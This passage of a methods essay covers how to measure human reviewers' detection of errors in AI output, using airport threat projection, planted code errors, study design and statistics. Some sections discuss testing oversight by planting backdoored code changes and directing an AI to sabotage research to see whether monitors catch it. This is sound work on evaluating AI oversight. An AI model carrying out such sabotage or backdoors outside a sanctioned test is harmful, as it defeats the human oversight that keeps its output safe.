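A short study may test reviewers before they have learned how a particular AI fails. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught far more defects after seeing their first results, so a study that stopped after one round would have underestimated reviewers who get quick feedback at work.

Feedback can also make people flag more without making them much better at judging. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read a training set with immediate feedback and then a second set. Their detection rate was 11.4% higher on the second set, but their rate of correctly clearing healthy women was 18.5% lower. They spent about the same time on each set. The sets contained different cases, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the change.

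Work doesn't always provide this feedback. Miglioretti and colleagues note that American radiologists often don't do the follow-up tests on women they recall, which limits their chances to learn whether they were right. A programmer whose tests fail within minutes learns faster than a physician who never hears what happened after they sent a message. So a study without feedback underestimates the programmer more than the physician, and one with feedback may overestimate the physician.

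### Which way each feature pushes the result

In the table, "too high" means the study's detection rate is probably higher than the rate at work. Each rating applies when the study has the feature and the job doesn't. Several features usually occur together, and their effects don't simply add up.

| Feature of the study | Likely detection rate | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are common | Too high | Strong for volunteers searching images, moderate for professionals, little from AI review |
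| Instructions reveal what to look for | Too high | Moderate, mainly from one phishing experiment |
| Participants know someone is observing them | Too high, if they would otherwise skip items | Mixed for visible behaviour, weak for noticing errors |
| Short session of watching events as they happen | Too high | Strong in the laboratory, untested in the AI studies above |
| Short session of reading finished work | About right or slightly too high | Moderate, from large mammography studies |
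| Short outputs | Too high | Moderate, including an experiment that varied where code defects appeared |
| Few items | Too high | Weak, because people tested early and late may differ |
| No interruptions or competing tasks | Too high | Moderate for monitoring automation, weak for reading finished work |
| Exclusion of careless participants | Too high | Weak, mainly from reasoning |
| Prompt feedback on mistakes | Too high | Weak, because practice and case difficulty may contribute |
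| No real consequences | Could be either | Weak |
| Fixed payment per session | Too low | Weak, mainly from reasoning |
| Missing tools, records or colleagues | Too low | Moderate for some medical tasks, weak for AI review |
| Inexperienced participants | Too low | Moderate, from comparisons between groups |
| Unfamiliar material | Too low | Weak |
| Errors that are harder than usual | Too low | Strong, because detection varies greatly from one error to another |
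| Cases chosen by whether past reviewers caught them | Could be either | Strong, because the bias follows from the arithmetic |

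## How can an evaluation reproduce real working conditions?

Measuring detection under conditions close to those of the job is safer than correcting a published detection rate for each of these features, because most of an employer's corrections would be guesses. Researchers can plant errors in real work, make laboratory sessions longer and duller, assign workloads at random, or recheck work that reviewers have already approved. Each design leaves some differences between the study and the job, so a good evaluation will probably combine several designs.

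### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports already plant test items in everyday work. Threat image projection is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. According to its page *Threat Image Projection*, the US Transportation Security Administration uses the software daily to test officers, keep them attentive and shape their training.

The most detailed evaluation is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. The software added an image of a threat to 2.9% of bags. When screeners suspected a threat, they pressed a button and learned immediately whether it was projected. If it was, they examined the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspected the bag further.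 The screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, but not which bags would have a projected threat.

The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of the items. They did better on projected threats, where the average detection rate stayed below 90% for the first two and a half years and then rose. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a typical screener's detection rate from 79% to about 85%. Projection scores therefore help identify better screeners, but they overstate the share of real items that screeners catch.

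Buser and colleagues suspect that projected images are often too easy. That is plausible, but the size of the gap also depends on the mix of items smuggled in the covert tests, because screeners did much worse on tests that the airport rated as more complex.

The airport's system couldn't measure false alarms, so its records can't separate sensitivity (d′) from the criterion (c). It counted rejected bags that had no projected threat, but many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Some systems for checked baggage avoid this problem by showing screeners complete stored images of both harmless and dangerous bags.

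Scoring one person fairly requires many test items. With about 100 projected threats per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, which took 214 threats on average. If 2.9% of bags contain a projected threat, a screener meets 214 threats in about 7,400 bags. At the same rate, a developer who reviews ten changes a day would need around three years to get an equally reliable score, if developers differ from one another about as much as screeners do. Planted errors in code review are therefore more practical for measuring a team than for scoring an individual developer.

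Routine seeding can also show how working conditions affect detection. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study of projection records in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. An airport can get such a result from its ordinary records, without a separate experiment.

### Does planting errors change how people review?

Planting errors makes errors more common. If 1% of code changes contain a serious error and an employer plants errors in another 3%, reviewers encounter errors four times as often. That doesn't matter if the employer intends to keep planting them, because reviewers will keep working under the conditions in which their detection rate was measured. But an employer who plants errors for one month and then stops will probably overestimate detection in the months that follow. Evans and colleagues limited this problem by keeping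 the added cancers rare.

Some researchers have added test cases to try to improve detection, with little success. In a 2014 mammography experiment described by AuntMinnieEurope, Sarah Lewis and colleagues at the University of Sydney had eight radiologists read two sets of 40 cases. One set contained four abnormal cases, and the other contained six because the researchers had added two easy ones shortly before a subtle cancer. Detection averaged 94% without the easy cases and 88% with them, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 63% to 60%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a second study, 16 radiologists read a set in which the easy cases came immediately before the subtle ones, and their performance didn't change significantly between the two halves.

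This experiment was too small to settle much. With four to six abnormal cases in a set, a single miss lowered a radiologist's detection rate by 17 to 25 percentage points. The radiologists may also have remembered cases from one set to the next. The lack of improvement is mildly reassuring for evaluators, because a test is better if it doesn't change how people review.

Adding many more test cases does change behaviour. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked people, mainly undergraduates, to search for simulated tumours. In one arrangement, two people independently checked each image, and 4% of the images contained a tumour. In the other, one person checked each image but also saw many extra images that always contained a tumour, which raised the share to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and why they were there. With the extra images, they found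 more of the tumours in the ordinary images, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and their ability to tell images with tumours from those without stayed roughly the same. The two arrangements also used second opinions differently, so the extra images may not explain the whole change.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 projected images. The screeners thought 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. People who notice such signs could start looking for them instead of weapons. In code review, the sign might be a change that nobody on the team asked for. Evaluators can check for this by asking experienced reviewers to sort planted errors from real ones.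 If the reviewers do much better than chance, the planted errors need to be more realistic.

Feedback also makes scores harder to interpret. The airport's average score on projected threats rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the images. The software drew on libraries of about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year, so screeners could have seen some many times.

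### Planting errors in AI output

Two papers from 2026 propose something similar for AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses one could get a break, a different task or retraining. They describe a missed canary as direct evidence of degraded judgement. That goes too far if it means a single miss, because a reviewer who steadily catches 70% of errors will miss some canaries without any decline in judgement.

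Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, focus more on AI developers themselves. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, they propose that developers plant flaws across their agents' activity, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that both automated monitors and human reviewers miss. They say outside testers have already done this to some automated monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of human reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds the same emphasis on automated systems in an earlier proposal to direct an AI to sabotage research and see whether a company's oversight caught it.

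An evaluation would need to separate the share of planted flaws that reach a reviewer from the share of those that the reviewer catches. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts of agent activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag, so most planted flaws would never reach a person. A combined share would therefore be almost useless for measuring how well people review. A company needs to know whether a flaw escaped because nobody opened the transcript or because somebody opened it and approved it, since hiring more reviewers would help only with unopened transcripts.

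For code review, a workable procedure might look like this:

1. Engineers collect mistakes that the company's agents have really made.
2. They take a new change awaiting review, check it thoroughly, and make a copy containing one of these mistakes.
3. A computer decides at random which reviewer gets the faulty copy, which gets a sound change for comparison, and when.
4. The reviewer works as usual. The system records the decision, any comments, and whether the reviewer opened the affected file.
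5. As soon as the reviewer decides, the system reveals the test and replaces the faulty copy with the sound original for normal review.
6. People who don't know which version the reviewer saw judge whether the comments identify the planted error.

Planting errors in reviewers' ordinary work gives the evaluator a known set of errors while keeping the reviewers' usual tools, colleagues and deadlines. But the planted errors may not resemble the ones that matter. Engineers who invent errors from scratch will tend to invent ones a human would make, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to spot. For instance, an agent might give a test of deceptive behaviour a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

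Evaluators may also forget to include omissions among the errors they plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. All the reviewers missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. People may likewise find it harder to notice a missing safety check than a wrong one.

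Past mistakes are a better source of test cases. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 265 code changes that introduced a flaw, each with a fixed version for comparison. Such a collection leaves out mistakes that nobody has found, so it probably contains too many that are easy to find.

An evaluation needs sound changes to measure a false-alarm rate. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, similarly urge vigilance researchers to use signal detection theory rather than rely on detection rates alone. But a change without a planted error isn't necessarily sound. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 supposedly clean changes. An AI reviewer rejected 40 of the clean ones, mostly because it judged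 their tests incomplete. In a comparison of eight models, most objections to clean changes were about real weaknesses, so someone has to read each objection before counting it as a false alarm.

### Keeping planted errors harmless

A projected gun exists only on the screener's monitor, and Anthropic likewise changed only the displayed text of its testers' commands. A faulty code change is harder to contain because other people and agents can copy it or build on it. The company's server should block the change from the product whatever the reviewer decides, and the faulty code should be stored where no agent can read it. A faulty AI-drafted patient message has to be kept from being sent without delaying the reply to the patient.

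Telling reviewers promptly whether a problem was planted stops them from spending an afternoon investigating a fake one or warning colleagues about it. It can also mislead them. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who rarely see a threat outside the projection system may assume a bag is safe once they learn that their alarm wasn't a test. An alarm that isn't a test deserves more attention, and the message to the reviewer should make that clear.

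The use of individual scores also needs limits. European Union rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Pistillo and colleagues cite a related precedent in medicine, where US clinical laboratories face sanctions if they don't process samples with known but undisclosed results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data for performance reviews, and that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target (Goodhart's law). A reviewer who fears a bad score can avoid one by objecting to anything slightly odd, which would raise the detection rate but waste time.

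An outside researcher can keep the names and give the employer only team results. Extra training for individuals could be reasonable once they have seen enough planted errors, but most programmers would need years to see that many.

### Consent and deception

Phishing researchers have faced the same conflict between realism and honesty. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz say that the demands of ethics and accuracy conflict. An ethical experiment must not expose participants to any risk, but the precautions may change how participants perceive the attack. The measured success rate may therefore be only an upper or lower limit on the real rate.

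The case for deception is that people behave differently when they know someone is monitoring them. *To Deceive or not to Deceive* makes this point, but adds that covert monitoring exposes researchers to accusations of breaking the law. *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* accepts that realistic phishing tests involve deception and violate the usual rules on informed consent, but argues that they can still be ethical if researchers minimise the risks and protect confidentiality and privacy.

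Ethics boards restrict what researchers can withhold from participants. According to Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, researchers may leave out parts of the usual consent process only if the risk is minimal, the change doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study would otherwise be impracticable. Whenever possible, they must explain the study to participants afterwards.

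*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* adds that ethics codes allow deception only when no honest alternative is feasible, and that participants must be able to withdraw their data once they learn the truth. Online participants can close the browser before the explanation appears. Withdrawals can also bias the result. If 50 of 100 reviewers miss an error and ten of those 50 withdraw out of embarrassment, the detection rate rises from 50% to 56%.

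Deceiving employees is harder to defend than deceiving volunteers, because employees have less freedom to refuse and must keep working with the people who deceived them. They may also stop trusting the review system. In live work, evaluators can instead ask staff to agree in advance to planted errors in some items over the coming months, without telling them when the errors will appear or what kind they will be. This seems to reduce realism only slightly. Airport screeners already work under similar conditions. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had also agreed to take part, and each saw an average of only eight test cases among their normal work.

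The same notice, given a few minutes before a laboratory session, would put everyone on alert. Hiding the study's purpose is therefore easier to justify in a laboratory, as long as the risk is minimal and participants get a full explanation at the end.

### Longer and duller laboratory sessions

Research on vigilance at work relies heavily on laboratory simulations, according to the scoping review *The dangers of occupational vigilance* (2026). Researchers are now paying more attention to other settings. *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) gives practical guidance for studies outside the lab. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) suggests that some vigilance tasks would work online, but advises researchers to consider a task's type and length before moving it.

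Researchers can make a laboratory session more realistic by recruiting people to do the ordinary job, such as answering patients' messages with AI drafts, without mentioning errors. They can begin with a long run of correct drafts, add interruptions or a competing task, and keep errors rare. They can also keep the results of participants who rush, because some employees rush too.

The main advantage of a laboratory study is control. Researchers know where every error is, and can give half of the participants errors in 2% of items and the other half errors in 20% while holding everything else constant. But participants know they are in a study, the material is unfamiliar to them, and missing an error harms nobody.

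A realistic error rate is feasible only when each item takes little time to review. A physician who spends 36 seconds on each message reads 300 in three hours and encounters six errors if 2% are wrong. A programmer who spends ten minutes on each change reviews 18 in that time, so at the same error rate most sessions would contain no error. For long items, the practical solution is to plant one error per person and test many people, as in Anthropic's test of command approval. A computer should choose the error's position at random before the session starts, so that early and late errors go to similar groups of people and a decline in detection is easier to interpret. The researchers should also report how many people quit before reaching the error.

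### Random workloads and random order

Randomly assigning workloads avoids the bias in company records, where the items reviewers rush tend to be easy. Each week, a computer gives half of the team a longer queue than usual and the other half a shorter one, then swaps them. The total workload stays the same, and busy weeks no longer coincide with particular people or difficult projects.

When researchers randomly assign reviewers to shorter or longer queues, the longer queue should stay within what the team already handles in a busy week, to protect staff and customers. Researchers also need to record working hours, because a reviewer who stays late to finish a long queue hasn't worked faster. Random assignment doesn't show which errors reviewers missed, so researchers must also plant errors or audit the work later.

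Changing the order of the files takes less work. The software can show a change's files from first to last for some reviewers and from last to first for others, much as the English mammography trial reversed its batches. This comparison measures the effect of a file's position within the change, but not the effect of having more files to read. Files that depend on each other may also be harder to follow in reverse, which could lower detection regardless of their position.

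### Rechecking approved work

The errors that reviewers miss are in the work they approved. To find them, an organisation can have other experts check a random sample of approved items more slowly. These auditors shouldn't know what the original reviewer decided, so the sample should also include some rejected items. This method covers real errors at their natural frequency, under normal working conditions.

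Auditing approved items for missed errors is laborious. If 2% of items are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, about 0.8% of approved items contain an error, so 1,000 audits would find about eight on average, even if the auditors missed none. Auditors will miss some, especially those convincing enough to have fooled the original reviewer. Adding known errors to the sample helps estimate what share of errors auditors miss, though only for errors of that kind.

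*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies log, for each AI-generated output, whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had, and whether each defect was found during review, before the product went into use, or afterwards. The paper rates the feasibility of this as low to moderate. A detection rate calculated from such a log would usually be too high, because defects that nobody ever finds aren't counted as misses.

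### A study of agent-written code

The following specification combines these designs for a company where 90 developers each review an average of ten agent-written changes a day.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks without planted errors, then eight weeks with them |
| Participants | All 90 developers who agree to take part, including those who review very quickly |
| Consent | Everyone agrees beforehand that some changes may contain planted errors, but doesn't know how many, when or of what kind |
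| Groups | 60 developers, chosen at random, receive planted errors and 30 don't |
| Planted errors | 240, or 1% of the changes that the 60 developers review, based on real mistakes by agents and including omissions |
| Sound comparisons | Another 240 changes that two engineers have checked thoroughly |
| Workload | Eight changes a day or twelve, switching every two weeks, with a random starting group |
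| Position of the error | A randomly chosen file within the change |
| Safeguards | The server blocks every faulty copy, developers learn of each test as soon as they decide, and the employer sees only team results |
| Main measure | Share of planted errors that developers identify or repair before approving the change |
| Other measures | Objections to sound changes, time spent, files opened and hours worked |
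| Audit | Two engineers recheck each of 600 ordinary approved changes, mixed with 60 that contain known errors |

The first two weeks give developers time to stop expecting a test in every change. After that, each of the 60 developers encounters a planted error about once every two weeks. Because the planted-error rate is 1% under both workloads, it shouldn't explain any difference in detection between busy and quiet weeks.

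An evaluation should report how often developers catch their first planted error separately from later ones, because the first comes before any feedback. If developers catch 40% of first errors and 60% of fourth ones, 40% is the better guide for a company that doesn't plant errors. The comparison should also adjust for workload and error difficulty.

Comparing the 30 developers who receive no planted errors with those who do shows whether planting errors changes how people review. Both groups have given the same consent, so they should be about equally aware of the study. The audit is poorly suited to this comparison because 300 approved changes from each group would contain only two or three errors if 0.8% are wrong. Review time and the number of comments are less direct measures, but they would reveal a change in behaviour sooner. The audit is more useful for checking whether the real errors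 that escape review resemble the planted ones.

Developers who have given general consent will still have some reason to suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted flaws to overstate how well people detect flaws in real work, because people act differently when they suspect they are being tested.

Checking the changes would take about 1,600 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. This assumes that two engineers each spend an hour on every one of the 480 changes that contain planted errors or serve as comparisons, and that auditors spend half an hour on each change they check. Over the same eight weeks, the 90 developers would spend about 6,000 hours reviewing, at ten minutes a change.

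## How can a study's detection rate be converted into an estimate for real work?

Few employers will devote most of an engineer's year to running their own evaluation, so most will start from a published detection rate. If the study reports enough detail, simple arithmetic can adjust that rate for some of the differences between the study and the job. Employers who run their own evaluation need the same arithmetic to decide how many errors to plant.

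### How precise is the figure?

Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Another 1,053 testers would have caught a slightly different number by chance. A 95% confidence interval measures this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

The familiar formula for the interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of trials. It fails when n is small. If reviewers catch six errors out of six, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if six trials had proved them perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of AI models and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

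(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Six catches out of six now give 61% to 100%.

| Result | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, 143 of 1,053 | (0.1376 ± 0.0208) / 1.0036 | 11.6% to 15.8% |
| *Looks Fine to Me*, 28 of 71 | (0.4214 ± 0.1169) / 1.0541 | 28.9% to 51.1% |

The interval for the programmers is five times as wide. Neither interval allows for any difference between the study and ordinary work.

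### Why 50 trials from one person aren't 50 trials

The Wilson formula treats every trial as independent, which is reasonable for Anthropic's testers because each saw one dangerous command. But if one careless person reviews 50 errors, their carelessness affects all 50 results. In the extreme case, where each reviewer catches either everything or nothing, testing someone on 50 errors provides no more information than testing them on one.

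When each reviewer has m trials, n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if reviewers are all equally good and 1 in the extreme case. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Then ρ is 0.15²/(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.094, and 500 trials are worth very different amounts:

| Design | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate margin of error |
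|---|---|---|
| 10 reviewers, 50 errors each | 89 | ±10 points |
| 100 reviewers, 5 errors each | 364 | ±5 points |
| 500 reviewers, 1 error each | 500 | ±4 points |

Tests of AI models have the same problem when they ask several questions about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test, so the test was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent answers. Lijo simulated 16 workers doing 15 tasks each. When the calculation ignored which worker had done each task, 95% intervals for the time saved by a tool contained the true value only 88% of the time.

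Differences between programmers mattered little in *Looks Fine to Me*. Of the 35 programmers with two usable results, 16 fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, 6 fixed both, and 13 fixed neither. If all the programmers had been equally good, the expected numbers would have been about 17, 5 and 13.

Differences between the defects matter much more. The 71 trials involved only six defects, with detection rates from 8% to 75%, so an employer who wants to know about hidden defects in general has, in effect, a sample of six. Even on the most favourable assumption, that the four defects between those extremes were equally hard, the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 62%. The researchers caution that their overall results are specific to the defects they chose. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, handles this by grouping its trials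 by planted error, of which there were 145. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, 11.6% to 15.8% is too narrow a range for dangerous commands in general.

### The price of realism

To estimate a detection rate p with a margin of error of h at 95% confidence, a study needs roughly 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h² independent errors for reviewers to catch or miss. When the detection rate is near 50%, 50 errors give a margin of about 14 percentage points, and 384 errors are needed for a margin of 5 points.

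Collecting even 50 errors takes a long time when they are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, reviewers have to read 5,000 items, which takes 50 hours at the 36 seconds a physician spends on a message.

| Error prevalence | Items needed for 50 errors | At 36 seconds each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1 hour | 17 hours |
| 10% | 500 | 5 hours | 83 hours |
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 hours | 833 hours |
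| 0.1% | 50,000 | 500 hours | 8,333 hours |

Pooling reviewers makes better use of the same total. Fifty physicians could each read 100 messages in an hour, with one error planted in each physician's batch. That gives 50 independent trials. If physicians differ as much as the reviewers in the example above, 50 errors read by one physician would be worth only about nine independent trials for estimating physicians' average detection rate. But an hour is too short to show what happens later in the day, and one trial per physician reveals almost nothing about any individual.

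Planting errors slowly in real work avoids most of the extra work, because people would review the other messages anyway. If one message in 100 contained a planted error, ten physicians who each review 150 messages a day would encounter 50 planted errors in four days. But if 1% of drafts are already wrong, planting errors at that rate doubles the error rate. Planting one in 400 takes 14 working days but raises the error rate only from 1% to 1.25%. The slower rate seems clearly better for a hospital that isn't in a hurry.

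Comparing detection rates under two workloads takes more planted errors than estimating a single rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, a study needs about 385 independent trials under each workload. The code-review design described earlier plants 240 errors, 120 under each workload. It can estimate the overall detection rate to within about 7 points, but it would be likely to detect a difference between busy and quiet weeks only if that difference were about 18 points or more. A company that ran the study and found no significant effect of workload therefore couldn't conclude that workload is harmless.

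### Reweighting to the conditions of the job

If a study reports detection separately for different conditions, an employer can combine the rates in the proportions that apply to the job. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. In a job where 80% of prompts come late, the estimate is

0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 5% = 7.4%

A session of 250 prompts has about this mix, if the first 50 count as early. The calculation is rough because Anthropic doesn't define "early" or give a figure for the prompts in between.

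The weights should be shares of the errors, not of the items. If an early command were twice as likely to be dangerous as a late one, a third of the dangerous commands would come early, and the estimate would be 9%.

Reweighting also makes the estimate depend mostly on what may be the smallest group. If 100 testers saw the dangerous command late and five of them caught it, the 95% interval for their detection rate would be 2% to 11%. If nobody in a study gets past 50 prompts, there is no data to estimate the detection rate for late prompts.

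The method assumes that detection depends only on the conditions used for weighting. Here, a user at their 60th prompt at work would have to be as likely to catch a dangerous command as a tester at their 60th prompt in the study. This assumption would fail if only hasty testers got that far, as in the earlier example. In a job that required everyone to continue, the true rate would then stay at 17%, more than twice the reweighted estimate of 7.4%. The assumption could also fail if the weights leave out conditions that affect detection, such as the low stakes of the study or a user's long experience with the agent.

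Adjusting for two conditions at once is riskier still unless the study tested them together. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors in short changes early in the day, 40% in short changes late in the day, and 30% in long changes early in the day. The drop from 60% to 40% can be treated as a loss of one third or of 20 points, so the estimate for long changes late in the day could be 20% or 10%. There is no basis for choosing between them if the study didn't test long changes late in the day.

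A small overestimate of the detection rate matters most when an employer relies on reviewers to catch nearly every error. If the rate drops from 95% to 90%, the number of escaped errors doubles. A drop from 13.6% to 7.4% nearly halves the detection rate but increases escaped errors by only 7%, because most errors were escaping anyway.

### Estimating errors that nobody planted

An employer can also estimate the detection rate from real errors, even without knowing how many there are, by having two people check the same work separately. The share of the errors found by the first person that the second also finds is an estimate of the second person's detection rate. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks.

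Suppose Ana finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, with 10 in common. Ben found half of Ana's errors. If he finds errors independently of her, he probably found about half of all the errors, so his 15 imply a total of 30. In general:

total = (Ana's errors × Ben's errors) / errors in common = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Suppose Ana finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15 in the same work, and 10 of these are errors they both found. Ana found 10 of Ben's 15, so her estimated detection rate is 67%. Ben found 10 of Ana's 20, so his is 50%. If Ana's 20 errors are 67% of the total, there are about 30 errors. Ana and Ben found 25 different errors between them, so about 5 escaped both. Only confirmed errors should count. If five of the errors that only Ana reported were false alarms, the estimated total would fall from 30 to 22 or 23.

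A small change in the overlap can change the estimate considerably. If the reviewers had 8 errors in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be 37 or 38, and the estimated number they both missed would double to 10 or 11. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, therefore prefer intervals to single figures. The method becomes almost useless when detection is low. If there are 100 errors and two reviewers each find 14, they will have about two in common, which gives an estimate of 98. The estimate would be 196 with one in common and 65 with three.

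Sometimes records show how many errors each of two reviewers found in each item, but not which ones. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows that the reviewers' detection rates can still be estimated from how closely their counts rise and fall together across items. This requires more items for the same precision than matching individual errors would. It also assumes that errors occur at the same average rate in every item, which is doubtful for AI output that ranges from routine to difficult.

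### Shared blind spots

The errors Ana misses are usually harder than others for Ben to find too, but the calculation for the two of them assumes they aren't. Suppose a program has 50 easy errors, which each reviewer catches 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each catches 20% of the time. Each reviewer finds 50 errors, 34 of them in common, so the formula estimates a total of about 74 errors instead of 100. It puts each reviewer's detection rate at 68% instead of the true 50%, and implies that about 8 errors were missed by both reviewers, when the real number is 34. The estimate also leaves out any errors that neither reviewer could ever find.

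Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to decide whether a document needs another inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) concluded that the method underestimates the faults that remain because software work doesn't fully meet its assumptions.

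In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared several versions of the capture-recapture method, using inspections by software professionals at NASA of requirements documents whose defects were already known. Most estimates of the number of defects were too low. With two or three inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use, and the one they thought best for three was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, the versions they recommended were typically off by between 5% and 16%.

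Those versions allow some defects to be harder to find than others. One of them, the jackknife, in its simplest form adds to the errors found a share of those that only one person found:

total = errors found + (k − 1)/k × errors found by one person only

where k is the number of inspectors. If four people find 25 errors and only one person noticed 8 of them, the estimate is 25 + 0.75 × 8 = 31.

Results from documents with known defects may not hold for real projects. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) studied requirements documents from a university course and found that estimates of the number of defects were too low after one inspection but too high after two.

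Few companies will have four people review each change, so they may want to use AI for the extra reviews, but AI reviewers may share blind spots. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which used groups of AI agents to look for software defects, three independent agents made identical errors, and more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that didn't exist. Pairing a person with an AI can cause the opposite problem. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. If Ana and an AI found 20 and 15 errors with only 3 in common, the formula would estimate 100 errors in total, although the two might be good at different things.

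### Are planted errors like real ones?

Planted errors give a detection rate without these assumptions about overlap, but the rate applies to real errors only if they are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues report that Musa and others considered planted software defects much easier to find than real ones. A planted error can clash with its surroundings in a way that a real one wouldn't. Lijo had an AI check financial briefs containing planted errors. Some of these errors gave one company a figure that belonged to another, so the same number appeared in the brief twice. The AI caught 89% of those, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of planted error.

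Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. The hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* had to pass the automatic checks, whereas some of an agent's real mistakes crash the program at once. An employer that knows what kinds of error its AI makes can weight the study's detection rate for each kind by how often that kind occurs in its own work. If a job's errors all resembled either the study's easiest or its hardest defects, the estimated detection rate would be 22% when 80% resembled the hardest and 62% when 80% resembled the easiest.

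A blind audit can test whether planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 12 real ones. If real errors are equally hard to find, there were 12/0.6 = 20 of them, and 8 are still in the 2,000 items the reviewers approved. Auditors who know neither this prediction nor the reviewers' decisions then check 500 of the approved items. They should find about two errors if the assumption of equal difficulty is right.

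If the auditors find six errors, the approved items contain about 24, and the reviewers caught only 12 of 36 real errors, or 33%. If the approved items contained only eight errors, an audit of this size would find six or more less than 1% of the time, so the planted errors were almost certainly too easy. Finding three would be weak evidence of this, because an audit would find three or more about a third of the time even with only eight errors. If the auditors found none, the approved items could still contain about ten.

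Auditors overlook errors too. If they catch 75% of the known errors mixed into their sample, the six real errors they found imply eight in the 500 items and 32 in all the approved work, and the reviewers' estimated detection rate falls to 27%. Comparisons between groups are more robust because, as Lijo points out, an audit that misses the same share of errors in both groups will make the difference between them look smaller but can't create one.

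### What a study should report

Some of these items follow recommendations by Miller and by Lijo, and most cost almost nothing to include:

- The number of errors shown and the number caught, for each kind of error and each working condition, as well as the overall percentage.
- How many reviewers took part, how many errors each one saw, and how many different errors there were.
- The number of correct items and how many of them reviewers flagged.
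- Error prevalence, and what reviewers knew about it.
- Session length, time spent on each item, and where in the session each error appeared.
- How many people dropped out or were excluded, at what point, and why.
- Where the errors came from, and the results of any audit that compared them with real ones.
- The anonymised data, with one row for each reviewer and item.
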